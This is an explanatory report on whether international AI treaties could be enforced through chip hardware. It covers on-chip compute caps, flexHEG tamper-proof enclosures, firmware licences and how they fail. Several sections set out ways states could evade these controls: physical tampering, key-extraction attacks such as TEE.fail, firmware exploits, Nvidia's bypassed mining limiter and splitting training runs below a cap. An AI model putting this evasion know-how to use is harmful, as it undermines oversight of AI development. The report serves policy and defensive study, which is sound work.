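# Can AI treaties enforce themselves through hardware? Tampering, smuggled chips and unprotected chips

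## What is automatic treaty enforcement, and what must be true for it to work alone?

Automatic treaty enforcement is a proposal for countries to build the limits of an international AI agreement into AI chips, the high-performance processors, mostly in data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run large AI models. Such a chip would block forbidden work by itself, without an official having to decide whether anyone broke the rules. No such treaty is in force, and as far as the open literature shows, nobody has made a chip that could enforce one. Most of what follows therefore rests on design studies, with some evidence from chip security, export controls and nuclear inspections.

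Treaty designers are drawn to chips because they are physical objects with few makers, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that depends on a few firms, with Nvidia designing the chips, TSMC fabricating them and ASML supplying key machinery. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave almost all other computing unaffected.

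### A cap on training compute

A treaty might cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under automatic enforcement, the chips would count these operations, and a training run would stop when it reached the cap. Domestic law already uses compute thresholds. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Both relied on developers to report their own figures, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

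A chip cannot enforce the cap by counting only its own operations, because developers spread a large training run over tens of thousands of chips. The count has to follow the model from chip to chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose that each device attach a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result it passes on, recording how many operations went into it. If devices A, B and C put X, Y and Z FLOP into a result K, the receipt for K records X + Y + Z. The chain of receipts goes back to the random numbers that training started from.

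Before a device merges or further processes earlier results, it adds up their receipts and blocks the step if the total would exceed the cap. If 50,000 chips each contribute 2 × 10²¹ operations, the model's total is exactly 10²⁶, though no single chip has come close to that figure. The receipts also protect secrets, because the devices can reduce them to "fewer than L FLOP" before anyone outside sees them.

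The devices must avoid counting the same work twice. A developer might also hide extra computation inside files that pass for training data, a problem Petrie and colleagues call open but probably solvable. A developer could also build one large system out of several separately trained networks, each under the cap, and a chip has no simple way to detect that the network it is training is part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting the cap conservatively. They also suggest having developers report basic facts about their training runs so that a regulator can look for suspicious clusters of similar ones, though this would make enforcement depend on people as well as hardware.

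### The parts of the machine

The AI chip does the arithmetic. Firmware is the low-level software that controls much of what the chip can do, and the manufacturer can usually update it. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity, its software or its state. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, so anyone who extracts the key can forge these statements.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already has some of these features. It has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature, and can produce attestation reports. Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers from strangers who share their machines, a much milder threat than a government trying to defeat the security of hardware it owns.

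The most developed proposal for treaty use is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues worked out in a three-part study for ARIA, a British public agency that funds speculative research. It adds two components to the AI chip:

- The **guarantee processor** is a second, general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions going in or out, and it writes the receipts, signs the claims and, if so configured, applies the rules. Its design would ideally be open source, so that rival states could check it for hidden weaknesses.
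- The **secure enclosure** is a casing around both processors and their memory. If its sensors register an attempt to get in, a self-contained circuit wipes the secret keys. It can also blow large numbers of microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which then never works again.

The guarantee processor would also need regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and would block the chip if the owner skipped one. The technical volume of the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also covers cheaper variants, from retrofitted hardware to changes in firmware or software alone.

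In principle, a developer could prove compliance with software alone by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, argues that such methods require far too much computation at the scale of AI, and that without hardware protection there are many cheap ways to undermine the monitoring.

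An operating licence is a signed permission that expires. Without a current one, the chip stops or slows down; Ansari describes a RAND design in which it falls to 1 per cent of its performance. The expiry date makes the licence work as an off-switch even though the owner controls which messages reach the chip. The owner could block an order to stop, but blocking a renewal would only let the licence expire. Licences are discretionary because somebody has to decide whether to renew them, whereas a compute cap applies the same test to every chip.

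### Evidence or prevention

Hardware like this can support two kinds of treaty. In what Petrie and colleagues call a verification-based agreement, the chip runs whatever its owner wants and supplies evidence of what it ran. A state that sees bad evidence, or gets none, can respond by imposing sanctions, cutting off chip sales or dropping its own restraint. In a ruleset agreement, the chips themselves block the forbidden work. Participating states sign the rules cryptographically, and the chips accept a change to the rules only if all the participants, or some large share of them, have signed it. A state that can manufacture chips could still leave by making new ones without the mechanism, but this would be slow enough to give the others time to react.

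A treaty can combine rulesets with verification. An owner could lock its chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and prove to others that it had done so. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also sketch a treaty that blocks certain dangerous training outright and requires verified safety-test results for other powerful models. They lean towards verification agreements overall, partly because a secretly discovered flaw could undermine a ruleset.

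Only the ruleset agreement offers a way to avoid findings, which are decisions by an authorised body that a party has breached the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, divides an AI agreement into its rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections. Automatic enforcement is an attempt to replace most of the institution's work with technical mechanisms.

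Automatic enforcement is attractive because it could avoid some problems with relying on states to enforce a treaty. Deciding whether a state has broken the rules takes time, and a trained model is easy to copy before the decision comes. The states that judge violations have allies and interests, and if the procedure gives any of them a veto, one vote can end the case. To show that a training run broke the rules, an inspector may also need to see code, data and facilities that a government regards as matters of national security. Petrie and colleagues say that a trusted third party could in principle look at everything and report only its conclusion, but that it is extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust. They intend their hardware to fill that role.

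Punishment is another weak point. Terrorist groups may not care about it and powerful states can often resist it, so finding that either has broken the rules may change nothing. If the chips prevent a breach, no punishment is needed. States still have to agree on what the chips will block, and any state whose signature is required can veto every later change.

### Three conditions for leaving the chips alone

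The original flexHEG idea, from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, was fully automatic. Flawless, tamper-proof devices would apply an agreed ruleset on the spot. They would report nothing to anybody, and no authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* still described "automated compliance guarantees" that would be robust even against tampering by states. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible for early versions, both technically and politically.

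Aarne and Petrie turn that conclusion into a usable test. They ask when a flexHEG system could do without a registry, meaning a record of which chips exist, who holds them and where. It would require all of the following:

1. Every device is perfectly tamper-proof and disables itself for good if someone interferes with it.
2. The mechanism can always block violations, so that nobody needs the threat of punishment.
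3. There is no concern that anyone will break the rules on chips outside the system.

Each condition removes one of the paper's reasons for keeping a registry. To check a random sample of chips for tampering, inspectors must know where the chips are. To retaliate, a state must know whose chips were used in the violation. Somebody must also notice if an owner is quietly collecting chips that lack the mechanism. If any of these three needs remains, the registry is still necessary, and it brings inspections and arguments about what the inspectors saw.

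Aarne and Petrie think the conditions might hold eventually but are "very unlikely to obtain" when states first seriously rely on the system. This is a judgement, with no probability attached and no test behind it, but they are trying to get the technology built and so have good reason to prefer the opposite answer. They expect even a ruleset agreement to involve some tracking and inspections, though they think a mature one might let most AI computing go largely untracked.

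Better engineering would not meet the requirement that rules always block violations, because harm often depends on what somebody does with an output. A model that searches a computer system for vulnerabilities performs the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, and the chip cannot reliably distinguish the two uses. Many notions of a "safe" model are also still too vague for a device to check. A treaty that relied on chips alone could therefore only cover things that chips can measure.

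A compute cap is one of those things, so it makes the best case for automation, but the other two conditions still apply and cause most of the trouble. Perfect tamper-proofing is a severe demand because commercial hardware security has a poor record against people who hold the device, and because some goals allow no failures. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking the limits on training would take a large number of compromised chips, but that smuggling a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one. However secure the protected chips are, a state could run forbidden work on chips made before the protections were required, or on new ones made in secret without them.

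### How far the technology has come

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, is the broadest engineering assessment of these proposals. It sorts 20 mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification and enforcement) and rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering effort but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear path to construction. The ratings that bear most directly on an automatic compute cap are these:

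| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Attestation built on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip, for governance | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG records of what a chip has done | Requires R&D |
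| Off-switches built into the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

Physical inspection is the only verification mechanism in Ansari's taxonomy that is rated as deployable now. This is a problem for automatic enforcement, which was supposed to make inspection unnecessary. The enforcement tools in the same category are also administrative: export controls, cloud companies refusing customers, and licensing that depends on reports.

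Ansari compares three designs for on-chip counting, each of which has a weakness. The first scatters thousands of tiny licence-checking blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. This gives redundancy but leaves every block exposed. The flexHEG design uses one guarded processor, which is easier to protect but is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option adapts the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters can be reached through firmware and were designed for debugging.

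Counting a chip's computation is nearly routine. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates floating-point throughput across an operator's whole fleet from a single hardware counter and the chip's clock speed. But this tool is for operators who want to know how efficiently their own machines run, and they have no motive to deceive themselves. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) consider the situation a treaty would face, where both the chip and the computer around it may be in untrustworthy hands. They measure timing and memory behaviour because current chips expose little trusted data about their own use, and they find signals that correlate with real computing activity. An inspector could use such signals to detect that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but they fall far short of the running total needed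 to enforce a cap at 10²⁶.

Scale is another obstacle. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing on AI chips, which encrypts work and attests to it, did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari repeats the limitation a year later but cites Petrie and colleagues for it, so the later date is weak evidence that the limitation applies to the newest hardware.

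According to Ansari, nobody has fabricated either the flexHEG design or the scattered off-switches, or tested them against physical attack. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ansari expects development to take 18 months to four years and wide enough adoption to take another four, for a total of six to eight years or more. If leading chip firms started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread enough by about 2032 to 2034 at the earliest. A few governments could impose such a requirement because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but that concentration erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are uncertain because the ratings are one author's reading of published work, not the judgment of an expert panel, and classified projects may be further along.

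## Can the hardware withstand someone who has it in their hands?

A treaty that left enforcement entirely to the chips would need perfectly tamper-proof devices, but most chip security is designed to stop outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that under a treaty, the user may be the attacker. A state that wants to break the rules owns the chip and controls the building around it, and its engineers can spend years trying to defeat the chip's protections.

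How much protection a treaty needs depends on whether the state holding the chips minds getting caught. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of the flexHEG study, distinguishes covert adversaries, who tamper only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who openly abandon the agreement. A company that cheats a domestic regulator is covert and has to involve few people because any employee might talk, though Volkswagen's emissions fraud still involved dozens. A state could put hundreds of specialists on a covert effort, since states routinely do secret work. If it drops the secrecy, it could employ thousands and turn whatever method they find into a routine process for its whole stock of chips.

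The state may also have helped to design the device, since rivals are more likely to trust hardware they helped to design. That would let it steer the design towards a weakness that its own laboratories know how to exploit. Petrie and Aarne say that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. Attack tools are also getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues mention scanning electron microscopes, which can image a finished chip, and focused ion beams, which can alter one. A treaty could hardly ban this kind of equipment, because chip makers need similar methods to find faults in their own products.

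### What the enclosure has to do

A secure enclosure must first detect an intrusion. One common design runs a fine conductive mesh through the walls and measures its electrical properties, which change if anyone breaks it. Another fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures changes in how they reflect. Other sensors can detect heat, radiation or odd voltages. Several sensors should be able to raise the alarm independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling just one. The sensors also need power at all times, even during shipping. The enclosure therefore needs a battery, or shippers have to keep the chips powered in transit, much as they keep some goods refrigerated.

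The enclosure must also protect the secret keys that the chip signs with. Designers can derive a key from the enclosure itself instead of storing it and wiping it after an alarm. No two enclosures are exactly alike, and a circuit can measure the differences and turn them into a key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Breaking the enclosure changes the measurements, so nobody can compute the key again. This protection works without a battery.

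One drawback of PUFs is that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. Another is that losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs something the key decrypts, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne note that a state would need to obtain a working copy of the firmware only once to revive all its chips, and that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

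After an alarm, the enclosure has to leave a sign for inspectors or disable the chip. The main flexHEG design uses microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne also discuss capacitors that designers could add to existing boards to send a destructive surge through the chip. A more experimental option is a layer of reactive material called nanothermite that would burn out critical parts.

### Leaving evidence or disabling the chip

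A tamper-evident enclosure is the easier kind to build. It probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, and it can use the same kinds of seals and round-the-clock cameras as nuclear monitoring. Data centres typically have the cameras already. Some Cold War seals proved breakable, but it would be hard to break the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

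However, a broken seal has no effect until an inspector sees it, and it does not restrain a state that no longer cares what inspectors see. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, but a ruleset agreement governs what the chips will do in future, so it needs enclosures that disable the chip before an attacker can get round the rules.

Both kinds of protection have to let heat out. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, while much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and small controllers that use very little power. If the protective layer sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds both, air or heat has to cross the wall, and an attacker might get in through any opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks every straight path,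 or keeping a closed loop of liquid inside and exchanging heat at the wall. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing protections have not been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips.

Repair is difficult because the enclosure should ideally stay sealed, and large clusters break down often. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to hardware problems. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design, but it contains more parts that can fail, and an attacker who breaches it reaches many chips. Operators could put spare chips in each enclosure and leave broken ones in place. This would suit Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where 72 chips connect through central switches, better than Google's grids, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

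A self-disabling chip can also destroy itself by mistake. If one chip in a thousand did so each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 chips a year. At $30,000 each, that is $3 million, or 0.1 per cent of the $3 billion the chips cost, plus the cost of interruptions to training. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent where regulations require the hardware, and 20 per cent with high-level political support.

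### The record so far

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives six reasons to doubt the security features of AI chips. The RAND working paper, which had not gone through formal peer review, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Challenge | What Baker and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Mixed track records | Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies, though some products have improved |
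| Weak security practices | Chip makers rarely seem to ask leading outside experts to attack their designs |
| Performance against security | Makers have commercial reasons to put speed and early release first |
| Untrusted supply chains | The verifier may distrust the companies that design and make the chips |
| Untrusted surroundings | A hostile party may control the building and the network |
| Lack of adaptability | Makers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, so they may have to replace the chips |

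Track records and security practices can improve, but Baker and colleagues consider the other four problems inherent. Replacing the chips could by itself be ruinously expensive. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

One expert interviewed said that whenever security researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a part that does nothing but security, they had been able to break its guarantees. Leading AI chips lack these modules, and several interviewees still wanted them added. A small dedicated part can fail, but it is easier to defend than a whole processor. Another expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security. Nvidia had no programme to reward outsiders who report flaws, and companies that do have one rarely pay more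 than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A government that wanted such a flaw for itself could easily outbid them.

Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024. These were in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for hardware roots of trust, the components used to verify the rest of a machine. The count is limited evidence of how insecure the hardware is, because companies that search harder find more flaws, and the total does not show how many of them would help someone escape a compute cap.

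Physical attacks on confidential computing are more direct evidence. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this technology should keep even the cloud company from seeing what its own machines compute. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on it:

- **Battering RAM** defeated the memory protection of Intel and AMD cloud processors with a device that KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, prices at under 50 euros, and SecurityWeek reported that the two companies did not appear concerned because the attack requires physical access.
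- **WireTap** broke the confidentiality of Intel's SGX, including its attestation keys, with about $1,000 of equipment according to The Hacker News (2025), and Intel replied that such physical attacks were out of scope and that it did not plan to list a vulnerability.
- **TEE.fail** extracted attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD systems with a setup that CyberInsider puts at under $1,000, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, left the company's position on physical attacks unchanged.

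TEE.fail matters most for a treaty because its effects reach AI chips. The attack steals keys from the server's main processor, and the version of Nvidia's confidential computing that Petrie and Aarne describe depends on that processor. Someone with the stolen keys can run AI work without any of the protections, according to SecurityWeek. Ordinary updates don't prevent the attack, because some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). Schneier adds that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must control the operating system. Needing that control would slow an intruder in someone else's data centre, but a state that owns the machine already has it.

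Intel's reply is reasonable for a product that protects cloud customers, but a treaty can't adopt the same position, because it has to cover hostile owners with physical access. The attacks show that server hardware of this generation can't substitute for a purpose-built enclosure, but because they were on commercial servers, they don't show that such an enclosure would fail. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, although they allow that existing mechanisms might be secure enough.

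### Could better designs hold?

Devices can become much harder for their own users to tamper with, as iPhones have. In the early to mid-2010s, iPhone owners commonly bypassed Apple's restrictions on what software they could run. According to a passage that Baker and colleagues quote, the publicly known methods now work only on phones whose operating system is several years out of date. This doesn't rule out secret methods that work on newer phones, and a state that had found a way into its own chips would keep it secret.

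Dedicated enclosures also have a respectable record. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. But the makers disclose little about their defences, so outsiders can't judge how well the devices would withstand an attack by a government. Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to get past, but that states can probably do it.

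Rival states would not accept secret defences, which is one reason to prefer open designs. If the security hardware is separate from the AI chip, designers can keep it simple, publish it and choose its suppliers carefully. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees described a laboratory that does "90%" of its test attacks on open-source hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its makers are more willing to fix the flaws the laboratory finds. A device could also carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority output. This would protect against a weakness planted by one manufacturer, though each extra supplier is another possible saboteur.

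Rival blocs could apply the same idea to the enclosure, with each building one layer. This would add less strength than it seems to, because a state presumably knows how to open the layer it built and only its rival's layer holds it back. The heat would also have to escape through both layers. But each side would at least know that the other had not designed all of its own restraints.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest connecting several defences so that each can trigger the others, which would stop an attacker from studying them one at a time. They also think the short working life of AI chips, which they estimate at around three years, offers some protection. If makers fix known flaws in each new generation, attackers have to start again. But a state that has broken the old chips can keep using them.

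Published timetables for this work are fairly short. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that operators could install the result within one to three years. They estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years, and expect a full outside effort to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If the work had begun when they wrote, those two years would end in November 2026, but in April 2026 Ansari still found no fabricated device.

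The enclosure in Petrie and Aarne's timetable is tamper-evident, so it depends on inspectors. They give no estimate for an enclosure that could stop a state that tampers openly, which an automatic treaty needs. They treat this as a possible separate project, worth starting if promising approaches emerge, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

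### Does a self-disabling chip make a finding unnecessary?

A supporter of automatic enforcement can answer that the enclosure doesn't have to be unbeatable. If tampering destroys the chip, the cheat loses it without any official having to find a violation. The loss also grows with the size of the violation. Suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds. Unlocking one chip then uses up ten on average, worth $300,000 at the H100 price above. Unlocking 50,000 for a forbidden training run would use up 500,000 chips worth $15 billion and destroy 450,000 of them, which few states could afford and even fewer could hide.

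This argument holds as long as most attacks fail. A successful attack does not trigger the self-destruct mechanism, so the chip keeps working and, if the attacker has its keys, keeps reporting that nothing is wrong. Petrie and Aarne propose that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate any device that stops sending it. The signal would expose failed attacks, but it can't distinguish an untouched chip from one whose defences an attacker has completely defeated.

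Attackers also get better with practice. A method that worked once in a thousand tries would use up about $30 million worth of chips, on average, before its first success. A state could afford that, and one success might be enough to steal a model. If the chips didn't report to anyone, nobody else would know about the practice either. If the state's engineers then improved the method until it worked nine times in ten, unlocking 50,000 chips would destroy only about 5,600 others. Nobody knows how hard it would be to get that far, and Petrie and Aarne say it is difficult to estimate what each additional device would cost to break.

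A state with a large stock of chips might be able to pass off 5,600 dead ones as ordinary losses, since chips fail for many reasons and some enclosures will raise false alarms. The losses work as a warning only if somebody counts them, asks the owner what happened and decides whether to believe the answer.

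## What changes when the weakness is in the firmware?

A state that breaks open its chips' enclosures has dead chips to explain. A flaw in the firmware could let it remove the limits through the chip's ordinary connections, with every enclosure intact. The main defence is secure boot, which stops a chip from running firmware that its manufacturer has not approved. With signed updates, it works like this:

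1. The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with a private key, which it keeps secret.
2. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.
3. When the chip starts, it checks the signature before it runs the firmware. If anyone has changed the firmware since the manufacturer signed it, the check fails and the chip doesn't start.
4. The chip also compares the version number with a stored minimum that can go up but never down. This is called rollback protection, and it stops the owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.
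5. The chip can attest to its stored minimum, so that a verifier knows which versions it will no longer run.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) designs an operating licence that uses only these features. Each licence names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. A licence for 10¹⁵ cycles, for example, would last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the chip hasn't used the licence before, and counts down the cycles until the chip halts. Petrie estimates that in the best case the design could reach both new chips and chips already sold within 12 months, compared with two to four years for a more robust version in hardware. He infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the necessary features, but he did not test the chip.

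A valid signature proves who issued the firmware, but the firmware may still contain mistakes. Rollback protection helps only after the owner has raised the chip's minimum version. Suppose the minimum is version 5, version 6 has a flaw and version 7 fixes it. If the owner has installed neither, the chip will still accept version 6, and Petrie warns that the owner could exploit the flaw indefinitely. Someone who steals the manufacturer's private key, or recruits an employee with access to it, can also make altered firmware look genuine.

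Baker and colleagues list mistakes in secure boot itself at large companies, including Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia. However, Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on the small processors inside Nvidia's AI chips appears to be formally verified, meaning someone has proved mathematically that it meets its specification. One of those processors has access to everything on the chip, including its memory, so a flaw there could be very serious.

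*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends firmware licences as a supplement to export controls and describes them as "not intended to achieve perfect security". That is a reasonable standard for export controls, where every smuggled chip that stops working is a gain. An automatic treaty needs a higher standard, because one firmware flaw could let a state remove the limits on all its chips at once.

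### How a firmware exploit differs from physical tampering

An attacker has to repeat physical tampering on every chip, whereas a firmware exploit may be expensive to find but is cheap to copy. If a state spent $50 million finding an exploit and used it on 50,000 chips, it would pay $1,000 per chip, and each further chip would cost almost nothing. The physical attack on 50,000 chips in the earlier example would use up $15 billion of hardware. Petrie therefore prioritizes defenses against attacks that spread cheaply to thousands of chips.

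A firmware exploit leaves the casing and seals untouched, so inspecting them won't reveal it. Attestation may still reveal altered software, unless the exploit gives the attacker control of the code or key that produces the attestations. In that case, the verifier would need evidence from outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring power use, which is difficult to falsify without physical changes and could reveal that the chip is misreporting its work.

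Firmware is easier to fix than circuits because makers can issue a corrected version. Baker and colleagues note an exception for firmware in read-only memory, such as the code that starts the boot process. Nobody can edit that code digitally, so a flaw in it is as permanent as a flaw in the circuits.

Intent is harder to prove with a firmware flaw than with physical tampering. An owner can't easily pass off a hole drilled through an enclosure as an accident, but may have installed a flawed firmware version in good faith, or put off an update to avoid interrupting a training run. Petrie and Aarne expect that companies trying to evade domestic rules might look for, or buy, firmware flaws that offer plausible deniability. To prove intent, a verifier would probably need documents or witnesses showing that the owner knew about the flaw and used it.

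### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Between 2021 and 2022, Nvidia tried to limit what owners could do with its graphics cards, but the owners eventually defeated the limit. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with gamers for scarce cards. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia announced that the drivers for its new RTX 3060, the software a computer uses to operate the card, would detect mining and halve the mining speed. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. The limit relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*).

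Within three weeks, Nvidia itself published a test driver that removed the limit, as it confirmed on 16 March, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia admits it accidentally unlocked the RTX 3060 for crypto miners* (2021). The driver contained code meant for internal development. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that many copies were already online.

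The repaired limit applied to cards shipped from mid-May 2021. These cards required a newer driver and could not use the faulty one, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* explains. Nvidia also extended the limit that month to newly made cards of three other models, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

By August 2021 NiceHash, a mining software company, could recover 70 per cent of the normal mining speed. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reports that on 7 May 2022 the company announced it could remove the limit completely on some cards. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* lists only two limited models as exceptions and says that independent testers confirmed the result. NiceHash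 soon recovered 90 per cent of the speed on those two. The improved limit had lasted about a year, and for most of that time it was only partly effective.

Nvidia's accidental release of the driver is the closest parallel to a treaty. The driver came from the maker, so checking its origin gave no protection. Nvidia couldn't recall the copies, and its repair was for new cards. Rollback protection and expiring licences would help a treaty chip, because its owner would eventually have to install the repair or lose the use of the chip.

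The case is weaker evidence of how long a treaty mechanism would last. Nvidia was managing the market for a consumer product and had no secure enclosure or inspectors. Petrie also thinks licensing is probably simpler to implement than the mining limit, because the firmware doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of work, though a ruleset that banned certain kinds of training would bring that difficulty back. A state trying to break the mechanism would have far more resources than NiceHash. It would also have no reason to announce its success, whereas NiceHash wanted people to use its software.

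### Who signs the patch?

On an ordinary device, only the maker signs a patch. Under a ruleset agreement, the parties must sign it, because anyone who could change the firmware without the others' approval could also change the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement where a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. If they can't agree on a new version before the current one expires, a majority of them can extend the current version.

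This arrangement can fail when one approver benefits from the flaw. That approver can refuse to sign the patch and plausibly object that it might contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The other approvers must then either extend the current version, which leaves the flaw open, or let it expire, which locks their own chips while the chips that the first approver has secretly freed keep running.

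Requiring only one signature would make extensions easier, but it would also let a state publicly approve a stricter update while secretly extending the old version for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

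The parties could instead let a majority approve patches. But a chip can't distinguish a genuine repair from a rule change that the majority calls a repair, so any state without a veto would have to trust the others not to combine against it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. An agreement between two blocs must either require both signatures, which lets either side block a patch, or accept just one, which lets either side rewrite the rules.

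Some protections against abuse also make flaws harder to repair. Designers could guarantee every owner a minimum amount of computing that no later update can take away, but then nobody could force a repair to the permanent code that provides it. Designers could also let owners decline updates, which would protect owners from harsher rules in future, but an owner who was exploiting a flaw would decline the patch.

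### Why a one-sided break could be worse than no lock at all

Aarne and Petrie worry most that one state will secretly find a flaw that quickly frees a very large number of chips from the rules, then block any change to the rules by withholding its signature. The other states would discover what had happened but couldn't respond in kind, because their chips would still enforce the rules. They would have to find an exploit of their own or manufacture new chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie fear that they might take drastic action instead, and think that even the possibility of such a break could make a ruleset agreement unacceptable to key states.

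They use a simple model to examine when an agreement would hold. Two blocs each choose between keeping the agreement and secretly breaking it. Once one side detects a breach, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted AI race follows. The model uses these values:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side.
- Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0.
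- The probability that the race ends in catastrophe is p.
- If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability q.

Breaking the agreement is therefore worth W × (1 − p) × q on average, and neither side gains by doing so as long as this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and p = 0.1 as reasonable values. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, the agreement is stable if q is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74 per cent. Other values give different limits:

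| Value of winning (W) | Probability of catastrophe (p) | Agreement is stable if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

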